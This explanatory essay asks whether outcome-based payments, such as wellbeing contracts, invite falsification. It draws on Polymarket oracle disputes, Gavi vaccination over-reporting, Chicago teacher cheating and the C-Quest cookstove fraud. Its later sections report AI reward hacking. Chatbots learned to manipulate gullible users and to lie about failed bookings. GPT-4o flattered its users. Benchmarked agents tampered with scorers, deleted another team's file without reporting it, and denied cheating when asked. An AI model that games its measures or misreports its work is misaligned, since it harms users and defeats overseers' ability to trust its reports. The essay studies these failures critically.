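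404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance on the town just before the bet settled, and that the advance later disappeared from the map. Users had bet $1.3 million, and a few stood to make profits of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town when that article appeared.

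In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November and apologised, but did not mention betting. On 18 November it removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, which ISW did not confirm. The record was certainly false, but nobody has shown publicly that the person who made the edit placed a bet or took money, so the motive is inferred from the timing.

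The bet's rule was precise, since anyone could see whether the intersection was red. But it tied payment to the colour of a map rather than control of a town, and it excluded later corrections. ISW says its map can change throughout the working day as staff review it. ISW now posts a note while edits are under way and another when the day's map is final. A contract based on the final version would not have paid out on this edit.

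ISW told 404 Media that it did not consent to anyone using its maps to settle bets. A clinic or charity that keeps wellbeing records for its own purposes could end up in the same situation, with outsiders taking an interest in what its staff write down.

### How does an optimistic oracle settle a dispute?

When users dispute an outcome, Polymarket turns to UMA, a separate service that runs an optimistic oracle. "Optimistic" means that the oracle accepts a posted answer unless someone objects in time. The process has several steps:

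1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "Yes", and puts down a deposit. (Later restrictions limit who may do this.)
2. Other people have a limited time to dispute the answer by putting down a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands and the bet pays out.
3. After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal. If another person disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote.
4. Holders of UMA's token vote, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. The majority's answer settles the bet.
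5. UMA rewards holders who voted with the majority and penalises those who voted against it.

In December 2026, for example, users challenged two "Yes" proposals in a bet about wallets thought to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, and the question went to a final review. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) explains that the answer depends on which wallets one company, Arkham, identifies as the creator's.

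This system is cheap because most questions never reach a vote. A proposer who gave a false answer to an easy question would probably just lose the deposit. But the questions that do reach voters are mostly hard ones.

The reward for voting with the majority is based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Many people who had to meet someone in New York, but couldn't agree on a time or place beforehand, would go to Times Square at noon because they would expect the other person to think of it too. Schelling called this kind of obvious choice a focal point. UMA relies on the truth being the focal point, so that even people who only want the reward will vote for the truth.

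Suppose a small voter gains r for siding with the majority, loses s for siding with the minority, and thinks that "No" will win with probability q. On average:

gain from voting No = qr − (1 − q)s

gain from voting Yes = (1 − q)r − qs

Voting "No" is better whenever q is more than one half. If r and s are both $10 and q is 0.7, a voter earns $4 on average by voting "No" and loses $4 on average by voting "Yes", even if the voter has seen proof that the answer is "Yes". The true answer affects the voter's average earnings only by influencing how other people vote.

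Rewarding voters for agreeing with each other works well when the facts are plain, because each voter expects the others to vote for the truth. Hochgürtel (2026) argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that the facts are usually less plain in disputed cases, since the two sides would have had little reason to fight over an obvious answer. Voters can also converge on a popular mistake or prejudice, and the system will reward them for it.

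A large voter can create a focal point by making its choice public. On 29 March 2026, the odds on a bet about whether Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken rose to 96.5% without fresh news. Barron's (2026) found that the market seemed to move because a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" on the chat service Discord. Kleros, a similar voting system, hides votes until everyone has finished, but voters can still announce how they intend to vote.

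### Voters with money on the answer

Polymarket's website calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter", but two voters on the Trump–Xi question had also bet on it. An analysis by the Wall Street Journal suggests that this is common. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises its findings:

- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
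- The Journal could link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

The last figure doesn't show how often a stake changed the result, since one small bet by one small voter is enough to count. It could also be too low, because people can bet through accounts that nobody has linked to them.

The penalty for voting with the minority does little to deter someone with a large bet. Suppose a voter would lose $1,000 in penalties but stands to win $900,000, the sum that Haim mentioned to Fabian. Voting for the outcome they bet on is worthwhile if it raises their chance of winning by more than about 0.11 percentage points. A holder with 10% of the votes could easily have that much influence on a close question.

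One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on. UMA.rocks, a group he belonged to, removed him over allegations of manipulation. He told the Journal that the choice was between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument is self-serving, but it points to a real difficulty, because the people who have studied the rules of an obscure bet are often the ones with money on it. Similarly, those who know most about a user's life (the user, the family and the assistant) may all gain from a particular answer.

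Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration from the start of 2026 to mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

The best-known accusation of a manipulated vote concerns a Polymarket bet of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April 2025. UMA's voters settled it as "Yes" in March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Users accused one large token holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

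That result is hard to defend, but the size of a holder's vote doesn't prove manipulation. Someone who expected "Yes" to win had a reason to vote for it even without a bet on the market. Polymarket's terms don't settle what counts as manipulation either, because they forbid it without defining it, as DL News points out. Two people accused of influencing votes told DL News that they had not used multiple accounts to sway opinion, and they accused other groups of coordinating.

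### What counts as a suit?

In some of the largest disputes, everyone had much the same evidence but disagreed about what a word meant. In 2025 users bet more than $237 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 25 June he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and the New York Post called a suit, according to *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds*. More photographs would not have settled whether it was one. The first proposed answer was "Yes". UMA's process overturned it on 1 July and made "No" final on 8 July, as Particle's *Polymarket Confirms 'No' Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats* reports. Critics blamed the influence of large token holders.

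A $345 million bet on peace between the United States and Iran ran into the same trouble in June 2026. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on 15 June that the decision was now up to UMA's token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. Many peace agreements begin as interim ones, and no one could know in June whether this one would last.

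UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, has defended its voters in such cases. In 2024 they decided that the evidence did not show that Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a crypto token, and Polymarket disagreed. Lambur told DL News that the voters had acted honestly and saw "No" as "the least bad answer in a difficult situation". His defence is reasonable when the question is vague, but it is of little help to someone who bet on a different reading of it.

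### Sold by May, or confirmed by May?

Even a question that looks precise can leave something out. In 2026 Polymarket asked whether Strategy, a company with very large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy later disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket had meanwhile added a clarification that critics say required public confirmation of a sale by the deadline. On 3 June UMA's voters settled the bet as "No".

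According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power went to "No". That is weak evidence that "No" was the right reading, because the figure counts tokens rather than people, and anyone who expected other voters to follow Polymarket's clarification had a financial reason to follow it too.

William Wood and Thomas Bush, two traders who had bet "Yes", sued Polymarket in a New York state court on 3 July. They accuse the company of breaking its contract and deceiving customers by changing the question after the event, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the $1 that each of their shares would have paid, plus other damages. The defendants also include Coplan and the company's marketing chief. Polymarket had not responded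 publicly when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) came out, and no ruling appears to be public.

The traders' reading of the question is more natural, since a sale on 30 May is a sale by 31 May no matter when the company announces it. Still, any contract needs a date after which new evidence doesn't count, or it could never pay. ACCESS has a comparable rule that counts a patient with missing final scores as a failure, but CMS published it before anyone enrolled.

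### Would wellbeing cause more disputes?

One way to tell manipulation from honest disagreement is to ask whether a complete recording of the event would settle the matter. A video of the Paris sensor would show whether someone had heated it, but a video of Zelensky wouldn't settle whether his outfit counted as a suit.

Wellbeing contracts would produce many disputes of the second sort. Edelman and colleagues imagine a fitness company that earns money for its members' lasting vitality. Suppose a member runs twice as far as she did a year ago but sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her friends. Two honest judges who knew everything about her year could disagree about whether her vitality had improved, and about how long an improvement must continue before it counts as lasting.

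A contract can avoid that argument with a numerical rule, as ACCESS does by requiring a 5-point fall on the depression questionnaire. But with a narrow rule, a manipulator knows exactly what to change. In the Myrnohrad bet, there was almost no room for argument about whether the intersection was red, and a single edit was enough to satisfy the rule. Cheats can exploit a vague rule too, because a voter who has bet on one answer can usually find a respectable argument for it.

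Judging wellbeing would also require private evidence. UMA's voters could look at public photographs of Zelensky, but to decide whether a user had become less lonely, voters might need to read her conversations and medical records. Few people would give those to anonymous token holders who may have bet on the answer.

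## Did people falsify the data when health, schooling or clean cooking was paid by results?

Governments and aid agencies have paid for measured improvements in people's lives for decades, usually with paper forms and no AI. In several of these programmes, somebody later measured the same thing in another way, so there is some evidence of how accurate the reported figures were.

| Programme | What the money or penalty depended on | Who produced the figures | Later check | Result |
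|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi's vaccination payments | Additional children vaccinated | Governments | Household surveys | 13.9 million reported, 7.4 million in surveys |
| Rwandan clinics | Number of services provided | Clinics | Interviews with patients | Less than 5% false |
| Chicago schools | Pupils' test scores | Tests given by teachers | Analysis of answer sheets | Serious cheating in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year |
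| C-Quest's cookstoves | Estimated cut in emissions | The company | Review by the credit registry | 5.0 million of 15.8 million credits were excess |

### $20 for each additional child

Gavi is an international alliance that helps poorer countries pay for vaccines. Under one of its early schemes, it invested in a country's vaccination services for three years, then paid $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3), according to Gavi. The payments relied entirely on the countries' own reports, according to CTV News' *Dozens of nations exaggerate vaccine figures*.

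Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official vaccination figures with independent surveys. Countries in Gavi's payment scheme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys showed only 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million when it should have paid about $150 million, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008).

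Of the 51 countries in the scheme, 23 overstated their increase in vaccinated children by less than double, ten by more than double, and six about fourfold. Eight reported too few children and so earned less than they were due. CTV News reported that Armenia, Somalia, Zimbabwe and Myanmar had vaccinated no additional children.

These gaps don't prove that anyone lied. Official figures were already too high before Gavi paid anybody. Worldwide, official DTP3 coverage was 81% in 1999, compared with 69% in surveys. By 2006 it was 90%, compared with 74% in surveys, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 16. Stephen Lim said he and his colleagues didn't know exactly why the gap existed, but suggested incomplete records or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. He also said the gaps clearly began to widen when Gavi started funding the countries. A commentary published with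 the study called its results suggestive rather than conclusive, according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*.

Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman used a better test in their 2015 paper on African statistics, *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. Gavi's scheme rewarded countries for DTP3 but not for measles vaccination. The same clinics give both vaccines and record them in much the same way, so bad record-keeping should affect both. Sandefur and Glassman found that official figures became more exaggerated for DTP3 relative to measles after the payments began, and concluded that governments had misreported to donors.

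They found a different problem in primary schools. When governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from household survey figures. Kenya, which abolished primary school fees in 2003, is one of their main examples. Here the national government was misled, because schools received more money if they listed more pupils. The operator of an AI agent could be misled in the same way, and might pass on its agent's figures without knowing that the agent had inflated them.

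### How reliable were the surveys?

Household surveys have their own errors. Interviewers copy a child's vaccination card or, if there is no card, ask what the parents remember. A table in *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of DTP3 coverage in Pakistan for 2012, one with an estimate of 65% and the other 81%. In the first, cards confirmed the vaccinations of only 32% of children, and most of the rest of the estimate came from parents' memories. In the second, cards confirmed 61%.

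Two honest surveys can differ by 16 points, which is as large as the worldwide gap between surveys and official figures in 2006. If one country's official figure disagrees with a single survey, that is therefore weak evidence of falsification. Averaging over many countries reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove the error that arises if parents everywhere tend to forget vaccinations. Some researchers have therefore looked for physical evidence. In Ethiopia, where official and survey figures conflicted badly, *Immunization Coverage Surveys and Linked Biomarker Serosurveys in Three Regions in Ethiopia* combined interviews with blood tests.

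### Did the children benefit anyway?

Gavi's support probably did raise vaccination coverage. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimated the effect using only household surveys, which countries had no financial reason to inflate. By this estimate, the support raised DTP vaccine coverage by about 8 percentage points and measles coverage by about 11. The estimates are imprecise (the DTP effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points), but even the low end is an improvement. They cover all of Gavi's support, including the vaccines it paid for, so they can't show how much the $20 reward contributed.

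Vaccination rose, but countries overstated the rise. If the surveys are right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child vaccinated instead of $20. That may still have been a good use of aid. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) warned against treating the study as a case against performance payments in general.

Record-keeping also seems to have improved in some places. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* looked at nine countries that each had two data audits between 2002 and 2005. Reporting and vaccination services had improved in all nine, and coverage had risen in eight. But there were no similar countries outside the scheme for comparison, so it is hard to know whether the payments or the audits caused the improvements.

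Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reports that Gavi froze the reward payments in December 2008. Its *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009) reports that Gavi had decided by the following April to resume them, although the researchers who did the study said it had not dealt with their main finding. In its reply to the study, Gavi said that its board wanted to strengthen governments' own data systems rather than build parallel ones. This is a sensible aim for a country that needs good health statistics for many purposes, but it leaves whoever is being paid in charge of the measurement.

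### Did clinics invent patients?

Many aid programmes pay clinics a fee for each service they provide, an arrangement called performance-based financing. A clinic can raise its income by treating more people or by adding invented names to its register. People who run these programmes call the invented names "phantom patients".

The best-known success is Rwanda, which paid clinics by results, including $4.59 for each baby delivered there. Auditors made unannounced visits to compare the clinics' reports with their registers. This would catch a clinic that reported more deliveries than it had recorded, but not one that recorded false deliveries. To look for false records, interviewers in a separate 2008 check traced about 1,000 patients and spoke to them in person. They found false reporting in fewer than 5% of cases.

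In *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment to primary health-care providers for performance* (The Lancet, 2011), Paulin Basinga and colleagues compared Rwandan clinics paid for performance with others that received the same amount of extra money without conditions. They measured the results by interviewing households, so a clinic couldn't improve its result by inflating the numbers in its register. Deliveries in clinics rose by 23%, and preventive visits by children under two rose by 56%. The share of women who completed four prenatal visits did not improve, nor did the share of children who were fully vaccinated.

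This is strong evidence that paying for results can change what clinics do, and that falsification doesn't have to be common. But the services were easy to verify. A woman knows whether she gave birth in a clinic, and she has little reason to lie to a stranger about it. Also, most of the measured gains were in the number of services people used, which doesn't directly measure their health.

Later results have been less impressive. The World Bank's 2022 report *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* drew on trials in several African countries and found that clinics given money without performance conditions usually improved about as much as those paid by results. If that is right, a payer could often get most of the benefit without giving anyone a reason to invent patients.

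Checking can also go wrong. In Burkina Faso, programme managers hired local associations to find a sample of patients and confirm that clinics had treated them. In *The unintended consequences of community verifications for performance-based financing in Burkina Faso* (2017), Anne-Marie Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues found that some of the verification data were also false, and that the visits put patients' confidentiality at risk. An interviewer who can't find a patient in a remote village may be tempted to fill in the form anyway. The privacy problem would be worse when measuring wellbeing, since a visit to ask about somebody's depression can reveal it to their family.

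Paying by results can also be expensive to run. Josephine Borghi and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2015 that a pilot in Tanzania cost $1.2 million in direct spending, or $2.3 million including the value of staff time and other existing resources. They describe the costs of managing the scheme and of producing and verifying the data as substantial. AI could make much of the paperwork cheaper, but somebody would still have to find the patients to verify the data.

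### Teachers who changed answers

The teacher in Greenville who gave her pupils the test answers was a single case. *Rotten Apples*, a 2003 paper by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, estimated how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools.

From 1996, Chicago could put a school on probation if too few of its pupils reached national norms in reading. Pupils in certain grades could also be made to repeat the year if they scored too low. Teachers gave the multiple-choice tests to their own classes and handled the answer sheets afterwards.

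Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or weak pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. The second was a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a fall the next, which is suspicious because children usually keep most of what they have really learned.

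Either sign can have an innocent explanation. A teacher may have drilled the class on one topic, or the class may have had a lucky day. But in honest classrooms the two signs should be mostly unrelated. Suppose we list the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 classrooms by each sign. By chance, only two or three classrooms would be on both lists. If 30 are on both, about 27 need another explanation.

Using this kind of reasoning, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because the method misses teachers who gave pupils extra time or changed only a few answers. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as the model of falsification would predict.

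The researchers were able to test their method in 2002, when the school district retested more than 100 classrooms, including some that had made large gains without any strange answers. Average scores in the most suspicious classrooms fell by more than a school year's worth of progress. Classrooms with large gains and normal answers mostly kept their gains. The method could therefore distinguish good teachers from cheats, which a check on large gains alone could not have done.

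An investigator could look for similar patterns in depression questionnaires, such as many patients of one company giving identical answers. This check might well catch a company that filled in the forms itself, but it works best against people who are careless or in a hurry, and a capable AI agent may be neither. It also wouldn't detect an assistant that had talked its users into giving more cheerful answers, because each user would still fill in the form in their own way. The second sign is also less useful for depression, because a relapse is much less suspicious than a child forgetting how to do fractions.

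### The cookstove credits

Nearly a billion Africans cook with charcoal or firewood. *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa's biggest bet for expanding clean cooking* (Olingo, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the smoke contributes to about 850,000 deaths a year on the continent. More efficient stoves can save fuel and may reduce the smoke. Many projects pay for them by selling carbon credits, each supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere.

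C-Quest Capital was one of the largest companies in this business. A registry calculated its credits by putting C-Quest's survey data into a formula, mainly how much fuel each household saved and how many stoves were still working. The money therefore depended on interviews and home visits that the company itself carried out, as might also happen under a wellbeing contract.

In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged C-Quest's founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* describes 2021 surveys of two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia, which showed only about half the expected savings. Newcombe allegedly called this "a disaster for us". Prosecutors allege that the executives then agreed to change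 the results and got someone outside the company to fill in false survey forms to match.

They also allege that staff who found missing or broken stoves in a survey sample rebuilt or repaired them and reported them as working. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator that brought a parallel civil case, says in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) that this could be very profitable because C-Quest surveyed only a small number of households and applied the result to all of them.

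For example, suppose a company has installed 100,000 stoves, visits 200 of them and finds 60 broken. An accurate report would earn credits for 70,000 stoves. If staff mend the 60 and report all 200 as working, the company earns credits for 100,000, so 60 repairs make 30,000 broken stoves count as working. With a million stoves, the same 60 repairs would earn ten times as many extra credits. The bZx attacker had a similar advantage. ACCESS counts every patient rather than a sample, so nobody can multiply one false score like this.

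### What did the safeguards do?

As safeguards, the system required outside reviewers to verify each project and the company to declare that its data were accurate. The CFTC alleges that Newcombe signed such declarations knowing they were false, and that the reviewers also received false data. It also says that he sat on the board of the registry that issued the credits.

The reviewers don't seem to have exposed the scheme. Prosecutors say C-Quest reported the misconduct before they or the public knew about it, and they declined to charge the company partly for that reason. C-Quest paid a civil penalty of $1 million, which Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025) says the CFTC had reduced substantially because the company cooperated. Leniency for companies that come forward may be worth copying in a wellbeing contract, but it depends on people inside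 the company finding out and objecting, and a company run mostly by AI agents might have few people who could.

The signed declarations didn't stop the alleged fraud, but they contain specific statements that the CFTC can challenge in court. Prosecutors in the Mango Markets case against Eisenberg had no statements as direct.

C-Quest's former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and is cooperating with prosecutors. Newcombe denies the allegations. His spokesperson has said the allegations are part of an attempt by the investment firm Vision Ridge to take over the company (reddmonitor, *C-Quest files for bankruptcy*). In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial of Newcombe and Goswami because Newcombe was being treated for cancer (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). No verdict appears to be public,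 and the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists nothing after the indictment. C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

### How many of the credits were excess?

Verra, the non-profit registry that issued the credits, has finished reviewing 22 of C-Quest's 26 cookstove projects. It found that it had issued 5,004,915 too many credits for those projects, nearly a third of the 15.8 million total, and has since cancelled that many. Two projects in Malawi account for two-thirds of the excess. In each, Verra cut the claimed savings by about 46%, close to the shortfall that C-Quest's executives allegedly saw in their own surveys. In a project in Mozambique, the cut was only 1.3%.

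Verra didn't say how many of the 5 million excess credits came from falsified data, so they shouldn't all be attributed to fraud. Even the corrected figures may be too high. Reporters from The Washington Post visited hundreds of homes that had received C-Quest stoves and found hardly anyone still using them, according to reddmonitor. Rain had damaged some stoves, so several villagers who used to cook outdoors moved theirs inside, where they breathed in more smoke. The company could earn credits for a stove that was making its owner's health worse, because the formula counted fuel and working stoves but not kitchen air quality.

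Projects can also earn too many credits without anyone falsifying data, if the formula is too generous. A UN body recently marked down one cookstove project's credits by about 40%, according to I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026). Critics of a UN-approved project in Myanmar say it may be "systematically over credited" and that auditors working remotely can't check it properly in a war zone. The UN will review their concerns in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026). Better auditing of households would help with missing stoves, but if the formula credits each stove with saving twice as much wood as it does, an honest survey will still produce twice as many credits as it should.

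## Do AI agents manipulate the measurements they are rewarded on?

An AI system can learn to cheat on the measure it is rewarded on without anybody planning it. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the system's outputs. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common, so the system learns to lie if lies score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its reward or test without doing what the designers wanted.

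The score in a wellbeing contract would come largely from users, so the closest experiments are those that reward a chatbot for pleasing the people it talks to.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. The chatbot answered a batch of messages, and the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated this with new batches until its approval stopped rising.

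Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation they tried:

- Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
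- Users who were unsure whether to try something like smoking gave better ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users with strong political opinions got more and more agreement, however extreme the opinion.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The background notes on these users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful plans only with them, giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

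If an assistant talked 200 of its 10,000 users (2%) into each reporting a life satisfaction score 5 points higher, the average would rise by 0.1 points, worth $5,000 a month to the operator in the earlier example. An auditor who phoned 20 users at random would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching none of the 200.

Williams and colleagues had trouble fixing the problem. Adding ordinary safety data to the training made little difference to the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though the chatbot did score better on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but it made the manipulation harder to spot in the booking task. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

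The researchers also had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so an auditor who skimmed the reasoning for signs of bad intent might be reassured.

These experiments show what training can produce if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it. The researchers designed the feedback to reward manipulation, and they admit that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was too unstable to be useful. But larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

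### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Something similar happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

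In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the other reward signals. It also reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because it did well in trials with users.

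This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the users were real and OpenAI wasn't trying to make the model flatter people. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, and the thumbs-up reactions don't measure whether anyone's life got worse.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that please someone today and disappoint them next week, but it would do less against an assistant that influences its users every day.

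Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an AI agent or its operator was paid according to users' wellbeing scores. Most evidence about current models comes from tasks that a computer can score.

### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

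| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with freely downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

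Small differences between models mean little with so few scenarios. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters a lot.

Gray Swan counts several things as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. That isn't much like inflating a questionnaire score, so a model's overall cheating rate is only a rough guide to how often it would falsify a measurement.

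The agents in these tests also had no income at stake, and no real person's answers decided whether they succeeded. An operator with a wellbeing contract might train its agent on the scores that earn the operator money, which could greatly raise a rate that was low in testing. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it isn't entirely disinterested.

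Its tests of how models treat users may be more relevant to wellbeing. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics. An agent could do well on the cheating test and still manipulate people, because flattering a user doesn't break the rules of a coding task.

### Cheating when the rules forbid it

The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the agent went outside the scope of the task or did something explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the agents to cheat. Another AI model checked each run for violations, and because it can miss some, the institute treats its figures as minimums.

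All five models cheated, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese report on the study (茄子, 2026). Most of the models would not admit it when the institute asked them, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. A payer therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it manipulated its figures.

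*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether clear instructions would reduce cheating. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If this were the wellbeing score discussed earlier, 15.4 of the 41.5 points would be falsification.

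The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four of the models cheated more under some of the warnings. The remaining cheating also shifted from looking up solutions online towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which suggests that listing forbidden actions can redirect cheating as well as reduce it.

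The Dreadnode and AISI rates are hard to compare because the tasks and models differ. Both come from cybersecurity, where the task is to break into systems, so they may overstate how often the same models would cheat when helping someone sleep better.

This kind of cheating was already familiar by mid-2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one model never took the shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models wrote out a rationale in 72% of the episodes where they cheated, and quotes Thaman's view that models often present exploits "as legitimate problem-solving".

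Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of the complaints as reward hacking and 87 as faking a metric. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the total number of tasks agents performed is unknown, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rate. They are still some evidence that the problem occurs outside laboratories.

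### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model may behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects the grader to reward it. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

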